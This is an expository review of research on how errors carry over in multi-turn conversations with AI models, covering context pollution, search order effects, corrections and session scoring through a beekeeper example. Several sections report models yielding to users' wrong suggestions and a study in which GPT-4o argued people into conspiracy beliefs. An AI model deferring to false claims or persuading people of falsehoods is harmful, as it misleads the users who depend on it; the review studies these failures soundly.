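A more direct test is to delete the assistant's replies and keep the user's messages. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, did this with maths problems split as in Laban and Hayashi's experiment. Without their earlier replies, models recovered part of the accuracy they had lost. In some of the recovered cases, the model had originally reached a wrong answer because of a detail it invented early on. In another, faulty reasoning had led it to call the problem impossible.

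Huang and colleagues also used logs of real conversations with assistants. Four models, the strongest being OpenAI's GPT-5.2, wrote the next reply from different versions of the conversation history, and another model judged the replies. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often produced better replies than keeping the full text. Keeping only the last exchange usually worked about as well as keeping everything. Deleting all the assistant's replies lowered quality modestly, and deleting the user's messages too lowered it a lot.

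So much text was dispensable partly because 36.4% of the later user messages made sense without any history. Other messages do need the earlier replies, such as a complaint that the second reference in a list does not work. Deleting all the assistant's replies is therefore too crude as a general remedy.

#### How often old replies spoil new ones

Huang and colleagues call it *context pollution* when errors or habits from earlier replies carry over into later ones. They used a model to check for this in 729 replies that GPT-5.2 wrote to messages from 150 real conversations. This check flagged 14.3% of the replies, and 39.3% of the conversations contained at least one flagged reply.

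In the most common type, with 39 cases, the new reply followed the pattern of an old one instead of the user's latest instruction. Another 30 cases involved reused code. In one example, a user asked for a different way of grouping data, and the new program kept a setting that belonged to the old method. The beekeeper's problem is closest to the third type, in which the assistant repeats a false fact from an earlier reply as if it were true. This happened in 27 replies, or about 4% of all replies. Most replies probably had no earlier false fact to repeat, so the 4% does not measure how often an existing error returns.

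To check whether length alone was to blame, Huang and colleagues replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. None of the 96 flagged cases they retested still showed pollution. This makes length an unlikely explanation, but the result was partly to be expected. A model can hardly repeat a false fact from a reply that has been removed, and some of the flagged errors might have disappeared in a second attempt even with the original history.

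The replies in these histories also came from the logged conversations, and GPT-5.2 had not written them. It still treated text in the assistant's position as its own. In one retest, it apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies.

### Separating the causes

A model may do worse in a conversation for at least three reasons that are easy to confuse: the researchers reworded the task, the model lacked information at first, or it relied on its own earlier answer. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, show how much rewording can matter when an assistant looks up documents before it answers. They split 750 questions that each require several linked facts, and tested ten models with seven search methods and with no search. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely their wording matched the correct answer.

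Comparing the full, concatenated and sharded conditions separates the effect of rewording the question from the effect of spreading it over several turns. BM25, which matches keywords, lost 11.7 points to rewording because the reworded question found fewer of the right documents. It regained 5.2 points when the pieces were spread over several turns, since each turn set off a new search. HippoRAG, which first uses a language model to pick out the names in a question, lost only 1.4 points to rewording but another 3.4 to the spread over turns. Comparing only the original question with the conversation would have shown similar losses for the two methods (6.5 and 4.8 points) and hidden their different causes.

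| Possible cause | Comparison that helps to isolate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording of the task | The original instruction, or all the pieces in one message | Small loss in Laban and Hayashi's tasks; up to 11.7 points in Handa and Azad's |
| Information missing at first | Split tasks in which early turns lack necessary details, or contain all that is needed | Large losses on most of Laban and Hayashi's main tasks; none on translation |
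| Reliance on earlier answers | The same user messages, with or without the assistant's replies | Partial recovery on maths problems without the replies |

In an extra test by Laban and Hayashi, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document about as well when they received it two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once. Multiple turns are therefore not harmful in themselves. But the test does not fully isolate the effect of missing information, because a model that can translate each part correctly also has no early error to carry forward.

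The second and third causes often work together, because the assistant gives a wrong early answer when it lacks information and then keeps the error by relying on that answer. Asking the beekeeper for a mite count could have prevented the wrong diagnosis, while deleting the diagnosis later would only have limited its consequences.

#### When later questions are harder

In real conversations, later answers may also be worse because follow-up questions are harder than first ones. For *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected conversations between patients and doctors from an online forum and had five models answer the patients' questions in order. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the third. After a wrong reply, its next reply was wrong 38.6% of the time, compared with 6.3% after a fully correct one. Across the five models, an error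 was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely after a wrong reply as after a fully correct one.

This pattern suggests that errors spread, but it could also arise because difficult cases are difficult at every turn. Munnangi and Savage therefore replaced the models' earlier replies with the doctors' real ones. If earlier mistakes had caused most of the decline, scores should have recovered. Instead, GPT-5's score on the third question fell further, to 50.0, and two other models also did significantly worse. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly improved, by 3.6 points.

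Munnangi and Savage conclude that harder questions caused most of the decline. However, replacing GPT-5's replies, which averaged 386 words, with the doctors' replies, which averaged 62, changed more than correctness. It also removed a lot of text that GPT-5 could have reused. In addition, the patients had written their follow-up questions to the doctors, so a model's mistake could not affect what they asked next.

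### How newer models do

All the models in Laban and Hayashi's experiment are now old. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with simulated users who also changed their minds. These users could reveal a detail late, correct an earlier one, or switch from a related task to the final one. Each change in the table happened twice per conversation, and the figures are GPT 5.5's accuracy on the final task.

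| Changes during the conversation | Maths | Database queries | Document search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single message) | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Details revealed late | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Details corrected | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Task switched | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

GPT 5.5 lost only 3 points on maths when details arrived late, while GPT-4.1 lost 21 in Laban and Hayashi's experiment. Some of the difference is probably due to progress in the models, but the earlier test was also harder because it split each problem into as many pieces as possible. Switching tasks still caused a substantial loss on maths and database queries, presumably because the model has to discard part of what it has read and keep the rest.

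Of these tasks, document search is closest to the beekeeper's inquiry, and late details caused the largest loss there, 19 points. Document search had only 100 questions, so each figure in its column has a margin of error of about 10 points, which may be why GPT 5.5 did better with all three changes than with late details alone. Tack and colleagues compared the conversations with the tasks in their original wording, so rewording may account for some of the losses.

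With all three changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 16 points on maths but only 2 on software repair. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to 0% on software repair in the same condition. It often ran out of permitted tool calls, so that score is weak evidence about whether an earlier error misled it.

Recaps still help newer models. When Tack and colleagues restated the user's current request in full at every turn, GPT 5.5's accuracy on database queries with task switches rose from 65% to 75%, short of the 80% it reached with a single message. In Handa and Azad's study, recaps recovered the whole loss for the search methods least sensitive to rewording and part of it for the others.

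In that study, Google's Gemma-4-31B scored only 0.7 points lower in conversations than on full questions, averaged over the search methods. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had the highest scores in both conditions, dropped 5.4 points. Llama-3.3-70B scored 5.1 points higher than Gemma on full questions but about the same in conversations. A developer therefore cannot infer from single-message tests which model will do best over a session. The gap between Gemma's better and worse runs also nearly doubled in conversations, so even Gemma became less predictable.

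### Order effects when the assistant searches

An assistant that searches the web adds the results to its context, where they can affect later steps much as an earlier reply does. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They created small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that no model could know the answers beforehand. One question was who had directed a certain symposium in 2003.

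The first search always returned the same three documents. One supported the right answer, one supported a wrong answer, and one was irrelevant. Xiao and Yu changed only whether the right-answer or the wrong-answer document came first. Each model had three actions in total, so after one search it could open two documents.

In nine of the ten models, putting the wrong document first made the wrong answer more common, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The increase was 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, too many responses were missing to tell whether the effect was an increase or a decrease. When models received the full text of all the relevant documents at once, Xiao and Yu detected an order effect in only one model.

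The two tests also differed in how much evidence the models had. The first page of results contained one document for each answer, so a model had little reason to prefer either, and several models often declined to choose. In Xiao and Yu's printed example, the complete set had three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one. Order may matter mainly when the evidence is balanced and the model stops searching early.

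When the wrong document came first, opening the right one kept some models from giving the wrong answer, but not others. Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials where it opened the right document, and in 43% of those where it didn't. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66% of trials even after opening the right document.

#### Unsuccessful searches and mistaken users

Xiao and Yu also started some conversations with a record of ten searches that had led nowhere, and checked whether the model then tried a better approach. Qwen3-Next always did when there was no such record. It did so 87% of the time after ten irrelevant searches of similar length, but only 23.5% of the time after ten searches along one false trail. The false trail also made seven other models less likely to try a better approach, but by much less (3.6 to 17.4 percentage points).

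Whether the notes described these searches as the model's own work or as another assistant's made no detectable difference. The content of the earlier text may therefore matter more than who wrote it. If so, a user who pastes one assistant's wrong diagnosis into a chat with another could pass the error on.

In another test, some users added a wrong guess to their question and asked the model to check it. This lowered six models' accuracy by 15 to 44 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points, and its searches found evidence against the guess much less often. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. The beekeeper's later questions would work like such a guess. By her second message, the pesticide explanation is in both the assistant's reply and her own question.

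Instructing models to look for evidence against the leading answer had mixed results in this test. Accuracy rose by 30 points for GLM-5 and 23 for Qwen3-Next, but fell by 10.5 for MiniMax M2.5, even though that model opened more contrary evidence.

### How a model's probabilities change with the evidence

These tests score final answers. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) instead tracked how models' probabilities changed over a conversation. It used multiple-choice questions and measured the probability each model assigned to each option, rather than asking the model to state a probability in words. The seven models tested came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are several generations old.

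In the simplest test, a model saw up to 100 flips of a biased coin, one per turn, and predicted the next flip. If every bias is equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

probability of heads = (1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far).

After six heads in eight flips, for example, the probability is 70%. All the models' estimates generally moved in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. An assistant that overreacted like this could treat a few weak signs of pesticide poisoning as near proof.

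Recognising a hidden cause did not guarantee good predictions from it. In a second test, models saw a user's film ratings, judged which of four types the user belonged to, and predicted the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues measured how far the models' probabilities were from the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The largest Llama model was closer than the smallest on the type of user (45.4 against 61.4) but further off on the predicted rating (53.0 against 28.1). By analogy, an assistant might rate mites as the most likely cause when asked directly and still give advice that does not reflect that judgement.

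Taking part in a conversation also changed the models' judgements. In one test, they read about a social conflict and estimated the probability that the person telling the story was at fault. Their estimates were lower when they replied to that person as the story unfolded than when they read the same facts with only neutral acknowledgements in between. The difference was largest early on, and it shrank for the larger models as more evidence arrived.

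In a similar test with medical symptoms, five of the seven models gave the correct level of urgency a probability 5 to 17 percentage points lower when they talked with a simulated patient. The models' own replies may have influenced them, but the patient had also reworded the symptoms, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

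## What happens when the error is challenged or corrected

Suppose the beekeeper now finds mites on some dead bees and mentions them, and the assistant corrects its error by saying that mites, not pesticide, probably killed her colonies. By then, both of them have worked from the pesticide explanation for five turns, and either may go on using it.

### What people keep using after a correction

Much of the research on the continued influence effect, people's tendency to keep reasoning from a claim they know to be false, builds on a 1994 paper by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert. *I know It's false* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) describes that paper's first experiment. Students read short messages about a warehouse fire. One message suggested that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials in a closet with faulty wiring, and a later one said that the closet had been empty.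 A control group read from the start that it was empty. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but those who had read the false message referred to it much more often when they explained the fire, a difference of 1.52 standard deviations.

Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, used the same story to find out why. They asked 61 students questions such as what could have caused the explosions, and counted the answers that fitted the false explanation, which involved oil paint and gas cylinders. Students who saw no correction gave 3.88 such answers on average. Those who saw one gave 3.40, not significantly fewer, although 80% of them remembered the correction. In a third group's version of the story, the paint and gas were in a shop across the street, where they could not explain the fire, and that group gave only 1.13.

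In a second experiment, with 81 students, one version of the correction came with evidence of another cause, gasoline-soaked rags that suggested arson.

| What students read | Answers that fit paint and gas | Answers that fit arson | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a denial | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
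| Paint and gas, then a denial and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Empty closet from the start, and signs of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The denial alone made almost no difference. When students also read about signs of arson, they gave nearly as few paint-and-gas answers as those who had never read about paint in the closet, though they still mentioned the materials often. Johnson and Seifert suggest that people keep using a discredited cause when they have no other way to explain what happened.

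If the assistant tells the beekeeper only that pesticide was probably not to blame, she still has dead colonies to explain, and pesticide is the explanation she knows best. If it adds that mites weakened the bees in autumn, so that too few survived the winter, she has another explanation for the loss. A perfect reasoner would not need this help. The beekeeper originally gave mites 50% and everything other than mites and pesticide 20%, so ruling out pesticide should raise mites to 50/70, or about 71%. The students who got only a denial did not redistribute their beliefs in this way.

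### How much influence remains

Later research mostly found smaller effects than the 1994 paper. Laurent and colleagues confirmed the effect in French, but with only 44 people. They also describe two experiments by Connor Desai and Reimers in which people who read the false explanation and then a correction referred to the explanation no more often than a control group did. But the control group had read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas was really empty, and this denial may have suggested the false explanation to them.

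*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, a small effect of the misinformation remained after correction (a correlation of −0.05, or about 0.1 standard deviations). Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation, which favours an assistant that corrects itself. They worked less well when that source had seemed credible, when people had met the claim several times, and when time had passed before the correction. All three could apply to the beekeeper by her sixth message. The evidence on delay is mixed, though, since an immediate correction was no more effective than a later one in Johnson and Seifert's 1994 experiments.

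Whether corrections count as successful also depends on the comparison. Comparing corrected people with people who saw only the misinformation shows how much the correction helped, while comparing them with people who never saw the misinformation shows how much of its influence remains. In a 2023 meta-analysis on scientific topics, Chan and Albarracín counted the first difference as positive and the second as negative, and pooled them. The pooled effect was 0.11 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero, and they concluded that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation were on average unsuccessful.

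Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that the pooling had produced this null result. A correction that removed exactly half of the misinformation's effect would score zero on the pooled measure. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended their method but reported the first comparison separately, as 0.39 standard deviations. Corrections therefore reduce the effect of misinformation but do not eliminate it.

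An error does not seem to be harder to retract just because it came first. *He did it! She did it! No, she did not!* (2015) reports experiments in which people read about two possible causes of an event. Retracting either cause worked equally well when both were equally recent, and people relied more on the more recent one. This is encouraging for the beekeeper, who would hear about mites last.

### Reversing a belief that a chatbot has just created

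In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested corrections to beliefs that came from a chatbot. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They then discussed it with GPT-4o, a since-replaced model that argued either for or against the theory. The first experiment used a version without the usual safeguards, and the second used the standard version. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100.

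Arguments for the theory raised belief by 13.7 points in the first experiment and 11.9 in the second. Arguments against it lowered belief by 12.1 and 12.9 points. In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its arguments against a theory still lowered belief by 11.2 points, but its arguments for one raised belief by only 4.8.

Only the people who had heard arguments for the theory got a correction. They read a notice that the AI might have misled them and answered questions to show they understood it. Then they talked to another chatbot, which had the transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in detail. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second, it fell by 14.6 points, to 3.2 points below that level.

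This looks much better than the results of the warehouse experiments, but the misleading conversation may still have had some effect after the correction. People who heard only the case against the theory ended 12.1 and 12.9 points below their starting level. Those whom the chatbot first misled and then corrected finished about 6 and 10 points higher than this group. The comparison is rough, because the corrective chat rebutted particular claims while the other chat argued against the whole theory. Still, continued influence would produce a gap in this direction.

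The two lines of research also measure different things. Costello and colleagues asked people directly how much they believed the theory. In Johnson and Seifert's first experiment, only 13.1% of the students blamed the paint and gas when asked directly what had caused the fire, but 64.5% referred to them at least once without adding that the information was wrong. Similarly, the beekeeper could say that mites killed her bees and still choose a site for her new hives by its distance from the fields, and a single belief rating would not show this.

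Costello and colleagues took their last measurement immediately after the correction, so their results do not show whether the false belief came back. An earlier study gives some reason for optimism. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that conversations with an AI weakened people's existing conspiracy beliefs, and that the effect did not fade over two months. The correcting chatbot in the newer experiments also had an advantage over ordinary assistants, because its instructions stated that the earlier claims were false.

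### Whether an objection makes the assistant more accurate

In an ordinary session, the user may have to question the assistant's answer herself. Doing so helps her only if the assistant switches to a right answer more readily than to a wrong one.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me!*, tested this with 17 models and three sets of medical questions. They turned each multiple-choice question into a conversation. The model first chose between the right answer and one wrong answer. If it chose correctly, the simulated user suggested another wrong answer at each turn and asked whether the model wanted to stick or switch. The share of right answers that survive to turn T is

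C_T = (1/n) Σᵢ Πₜ 1(answer to question i at turn t is the target),

where n is the number of questions, t runs from 1 to T, and the term 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is not. Multiplying the terms means that one wrong switch costs the model the whole question. If a model gets nine of ten questions right at turn 1, gives up two of those at turn 2 and one more at turn 3, its survival rate falls from 90% to 70% to 60%.

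On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, the models averaged 57.4% when they saw all the options at once and 41.0% when the wrong ones arrived one by one. GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, barely changed (90.5% and 89.8%). Guo and colleagues also report larger losses when the right response was "none of the above". But their baseline figures for that test are identical to the accuracy figures from the first test, so the size of these losses is doubtful.

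In a further test, the model had first rejected a wrong answer in favour of "none of the above". The user then suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. The table gives the percentage of these suggestions that models accepted on MedQA and on harder real cases from the medical journal *JAMA* and its sister journals.

| Model | MedQA: wrong suggestions | MedQA: right suggestions | *JAMA* cases: wrong suggestions | *JAMA* cases: right suggestions |
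|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 93.1% | 20.1% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 92.0% | 53.0% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.5% | 91.8% | 59.7% | 93.4% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 49.2% | 47.7% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Average of all 17 | 36.3% | 65.7% | 47.7% | 70.6% |

Guo and colleagues call it *blind switching* when a model accepts right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. This happened mainly with three Qwen 3 models and the smallest models from other families. The Qwen 3 models may have been choosing at random in this format rather than deferring to the user. They kept a right answer to the end about 6% of the time on MedQA and 13% on the other two sets, close to the odds of winning every toss in four coin tosses (6.25%) and in three (12.5%).

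The other models' agreement is least informative on hard questions, where a user most needs a second opinion. On the harder *JAMA* cases, GPT-4o accepts 94.4% of correct suggestions and 53.0% of incorrect ones. If half of a user's suggestions were right, 64% of those GPT-4o accepted would be right. For GPT-5.2, the figure would be 82% on the *JAMA* cases and 96% on MedQA.

#### Objecting without offering an answer

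Guo and colleagues' users always proposed an alternative, and the models in the switching test had not already given a wrong answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the effect of objecting from the effect of proposing an alternative. The models, mostly small open ones with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answered short factual questions. When the user only asked again or agreed, the models almost never replaced a wrong answer with the right one. An objection without an alternative ("I think that's wrong") made answers less stable but did not move them towards the correct answer.

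Tran then took 81 errors that one model, Qwen2.5-7B, had repeated when asked a second time. Asking more times corrected two of them, and opening a fresh chat corrected none. Letting the model abstain also corrected none, and it abstained on 62% of the questions it had been answering correctly as well as 94% of those it had been getting wrong. When the user stated the right answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the wording. It usually copied the user's words, so this need not mean that it recognised the answer as true. It also replaced many of its right answers when the user stated a plausible wrong one.

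The University of Arizona's *Generative AI Succumbs to Conversational Misinformed Pressure and Argument* (2026) seems to contradict this. It summarises a study of seven older models, four of which, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, corrected all their errors on a second attempt. The difference may lie in the choice of errors. A second attempt can fix a slip but will not supply a fact that the model lacks, and Tran, who used weaker models, deliberately kept only errors that had already survived a second attempt.

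The same distinction explains why a fresh chat failed in Tran's test, although deleting an assistant's earlier replies helped with the maths problems in the previous section. The errors on the maths problems came from the earlier conversation, but the model in Tran's test made its error at the first turn, when there was no earlier conversation.

The beekeeper can't correct the assistant by stating the right answer, because she came to it without knowing the answer. She could bring evidence instead. When Tran gave models a retrieved sentence that contained the right answer, the models corrected 67% to 76% of their persistent errors. When the sentence didn't contain the right answer, they corrected at most 16%, and in some tests such sentences made models abandon up to 70% of their correct answers. A mite count would therefore be more useful to the assistant than "Are you sure?" or another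 article about pesticides.

### Finding the inference that went wrong

Once an assistant knows that something has gone wrong, it has to decide which earlier conclusions to give up. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) proposes a method called Loci for cases where the assistant has misread what the user wants. Loci treats each exchange as an inference that rules out some options. When the user rejects a proposal, Loci estimates how likely it is that each inference ruled out the option she wanted.

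Suppose the beekeeper now wants a mite treatment and has five to choose from. The assistant has inferred that the treatment must work in cold weather, fit her budget and need only one application. The last inference is wrong, because she said she could visit the hives once a week, which would allow repeated applications. The assistant proposes treatment A, the only one that meets all three conditions, and she rejects it.

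To find the likely mistake, Loci checks which inferences would be wrong if she wanted each remaining treatment. Suppose the assistant assigns each inference a 90% chance of being right. Loci then multiplies a treatment's weight by 0.9 for every inference it fits and by 0.1 times q for every inference it contradicts, where q is the chance that a misreading would have produced that inference. For simplicity, this example sets q to 1 and starts with all treatments equally likely.

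| Treatment | Works in the cold | Fits the budget | One application | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | Yes | No | 0.081 | 32% |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | 0.081 | 32% |
| D | No | Yes | Yes | 0.081 | 32% |
| E | Yes | No | No | 0.009 | 4% |

The probability that an inference is wrong is the total probability of the treatments it rules out. For "one application" that is B, C and E, or 68%. For "works in the cold" it is D, or 32%, and for "fits the budget" it is E, or 4%. These add up to 104% because more than one inference could be wrong at once.

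Loci then compares the probability that the most doubtful inference is wrong with two thresholds. It keeps the inference if the probability is below the lower threshold, drops it without asking if the probability is above the upper one, and checks with the user if it is in between. With thresholds of 40% and 80%, the assistant would ask the beekeeper whether she needs a single application. If she says no, it drops that inference, keeps the other two and chooses between B and C. If she says yes, only D is left, so the inference about cold weather must be wrong and the assistant can drop it without another question. If there had been eight treatments like B and C instead of two, the probability that "one application" was wrong would have been 89%, and the assistant would have dropped it without asking.

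#### Repairing a conversation or restarting it

Morosini and colleagues tested Loci mainly on guessing games, in which an assistant identifies a hidden item by asking yes-or-no questions. They counted the extra interactions needed to reach the right answer after a first failure. The alternatives in the third column also looked for a faulty inference, but they used simpler rules, such as starting with the latest inference, and always checked the suspected inference with the user.

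| Task | Loci | Best simpler rule | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game with planted errors | 10.0 | 13.5 | 63.8 |
| Same game with 200 bird species | 20.5 | 23.8 | 428.4 |
| Guessing game in free conversation | 8.1 | 20.2 | 41.8 |
| Requests such as hotel bookings | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Restarting throws away correct inferences along with the wrong one, and the assistant can make the same mistake again. In the games with planted errors, new errors kept appearing during recovery, so methods that needed many questions were at a disadvantage. For the booking requests, the assistant could recover lost details with a few direct questions, so restarting took little more effort than Loci. In that task, always dropping the suspected inference took even less effort than deciding case by case.

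Llama 3.1 8B was poor at finding its own mistakes in free conversations where it played both the assistant and the user. Recovery took 41% fewer interactions when Loci, rather than the model itself, chose which of the model's inferences to check. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, though, and a stronger one might diagnose itself better.

Loci would not have caught the pesticide error, because it starts when a user rejects a proposal and the beekeeper accepted the diagnosis. It also relies on the user to confirm or deny an inference, and the beekeeper could do that for her own wishes but not for the cause of her bees' deaths. To apply the same idea to facts, an assistant would need a list of possible causes and a reliable check, such as a mite count.

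### Telling the user what no longer stands

Loci can drop an inference without mentioning it, because the user already knows what she wants. In the pesticide session, correcting the error silently would be a mistake. If the assistant just starts giving good advice about mites, the beekeeper may add it to her old plan and still move her hives unnecessarily.

The assistant should therefore state the old claim, withdraw it and name mites as the more likely cause. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* reports that retracted information had less influence when the correction reminded readers of the original claim. The assistant should then go through what she concluded from the old claim. What it told her about spray drift and beeswax is still true but does not explain her losses. The main reason for moving the hives no longer applies, and the new colonies need checking for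 mites.

The same message gives the assistant an up-to-date summary to work from, much like the recaps that helped models in the previous section. The summary should replace the pesticide diagnosis in any notes the assistant keeps, or the error may return as context pollution. Admitting the mistake may reduce the user's trust in the assistant, as noticed errors often do.

A warning at the start of the session is a weak substitute. According to *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), a detailed warning about the continued influence effect reduced people's reliance on retracted information, while a general reminder that facts often go unchecked helped less. The usual notice that AI can make mistakes resembles the general reminder, and it would not help the beekeeper work out which of her plans to change.

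## How to score a whole session

By the end of the corrected session, the beekeeper knows that mites killed her colonies, but she has spent five turns working from the wrong cause. To compare her session with others, researchers have to decide which outcome to score and whether to also score how the user reached it. To measure how much the first answer contributed to the outcome, they also need an experiment that isolates its effect.

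### What to score at the end

The most direct outcome is the probability she assigns to the right answer at the end of the session. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between that probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Suppose this time she gives mites a 40% chance before the session.

| When | Probability she gives to mites | Brier score |
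|---|---|---|
| Before the session | 40% | (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36 |
| After a bad session | 10% | (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 |
| After a good session | 80% | (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 |

The final score means little without the starting score. A user who goes from 95% to 80% on a true claim ends with a score of 0.04, which is better than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% to everything, even though the session made her belief less accurate.

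The Brier score gives people no reason to exaggerate. If a user believes a statement with probability p but reports q, she should expect a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when q equals p.

Researchers need more than a single session to measure *calibration*, the agreement between an assistant's stated confidence and how often its statements prove true. They need many sessions, and calibration alone is not enough.

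| What users say about mites at the end | Calibrated? | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone says 60% | Yes | 0.24 |
| Some say 90% and the rest 10%, and mites are to blame in 90% and 10% of their cases | Yes | 0.09 |
| Everyone says 90% | No | 0.33 |

The users in the first row are perfectly calibrated but have learned nothing about their own hives. Those in the last row would have scored better by answering 50%.

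Better beliefs do not always lead to better decisions. Say that treating a colony for mites costs £30 and saves a colony worth £150 if mites are the threat. Treatment is worthwhile if she gives mites more than a 20% chance. She would treat at 40% and at 80%, so the good session greatly improves her Brier score without changing this decision. After the bad session she does not treat, and loses £150 per colony instead of spending £30. A researcher who scored only this decision would find harm from bad sessions but no benefit from good ones, even if a good session also saved her from moving her hives for no reason. Researchers should therefore choose which decisions to score before the trial begins, and pick ones that different beliefs would change.

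The last kind of outcome is what the user can do later without the assistant, such as working out why a colony dies next winter. This is hard to measure mainly because some people do not come back or do not try again. *From Dialogue to Task* (2026) examined 259 occasions on which students got a practice question wrong. On 188 of them, the student talked to an AI system within 30 seconds. After those conversations, students were less likely to continue practising (odds ratio 0.37), but those who continued were more likely to answer correctly (2.78). The odds ratio for both continuing and answering correctly was 1.72, with a confidence interval that included no difference. Scoring only the students who continued would have shown a clear benefit, although the conversations may just have changed which students continued. Students also chose whether to talk to the AI, so even the combined figure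 does not show its effect.

### Scoring the path

A user may stop or act on what she has read at any turn, so researchers may also want to score her beliefs along the way. They can average the Brier score over all turns, or count the turns until she gives the right answer the highest probability.

Search engine researchers have a third method. Session-based discounted cumulated gain (sDCG), which Kalervo Järvelin and colleagues proposed in 2008, adds up the value of the results of each query and gives later queries less weight. Jiang and Allan, in *Correlation Between System and User Metrics in a Session*, state it as

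sDCG = Σᵢ DCG(qᵢ) / log_b(i + b − 1),

where DCG(qᵢ) is the value of the results for the i-th query and b sets how fast the weights fall. They use b = 4. *Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics* (2021) adapts the measure to conversations with one reply per turn. If a correct reply is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the first five turns have weights of 1, 0.86, 0.77, 0.71 and 0.67.

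The beekeeper could have either of two five-turn sessions about her dead bees. In the first, the assistant blames pesticide, answers two questions about pesticide correctly, then asks for a mite count and corrects itself. Her belief that mites killed the bees is 10%, 10%, 10%, 60% and 90% after turns 1 to 5. In the second, the assistant cautiously names mites as the cause in the first turn but makes minor factual mistakes in turns 2 and 4. Her belief stays at 70%.

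| Measure | Error, then correction | Cautious from the start | Which session does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final Brier score | 0.01 | 0.09 | Error, then correction |
| Average Brier score | 0.52 | 0.09 | Cautious |
| First turn with mites above 50% | 4 | 1 | Cautious |
| sDCG | 3.01 | 2.44 | Error, then correction |

The choice between the first two measures depends on when users leave. The average Brier score is the expected score if users are equally likely to leave after any of the five turns. The final score is right only if everyone stays to the end. If even 5% of the remaining users left after each turn, the session with the error would have an expected score of 0.13, worse than the cautious session's 0.09.

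The average number of turns to recovery can be misleading when some users never recover. If four out of ten users recover after two turns and the other six never do, the average among those who recovered is two turns, which makes the sessions look harmless. It is better to report the share of all users who have recovered by each turn.

#### Which turns deserve more weight

The discount in sDCG happens to rank the two original sessions sensibly. The session that was wrong about pesticide at turn 1 gets 3.01, and the one that was wrong about a date at turn 5 gets 3.35, although both have four correct replies. Järvelin and colleagues gave later queries less weight because writing another query takes effort, not to account for errors that spread.

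Other researchers give later queries more weight, according to *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (2024). One scheme in the *Meta-evaluation* paper gives turn 1 a weight of 1, turn 2 a weight of 2, and so on. With those weights, the pesticide session gets 93% of the available credit and the mite session 67%, so the ranking reverses. Neither scheme accounts for which reply the beekeeper's main belief depended on.

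In 2016, Jiang and Allan tested how well such measures match searchers' ratings of their own performance, using 80 sessions by 20 people. Plain sDCG had almost no correlation with these ratings (0.01). It rises with every extra query, whereas people who needed more queries tended to rate themselves lower. Dividing sDCG by the number of queries raised the correlation to 0.40, and also removing the discount did not change it. The quality of the last query's results had a correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.26 for the first query's.

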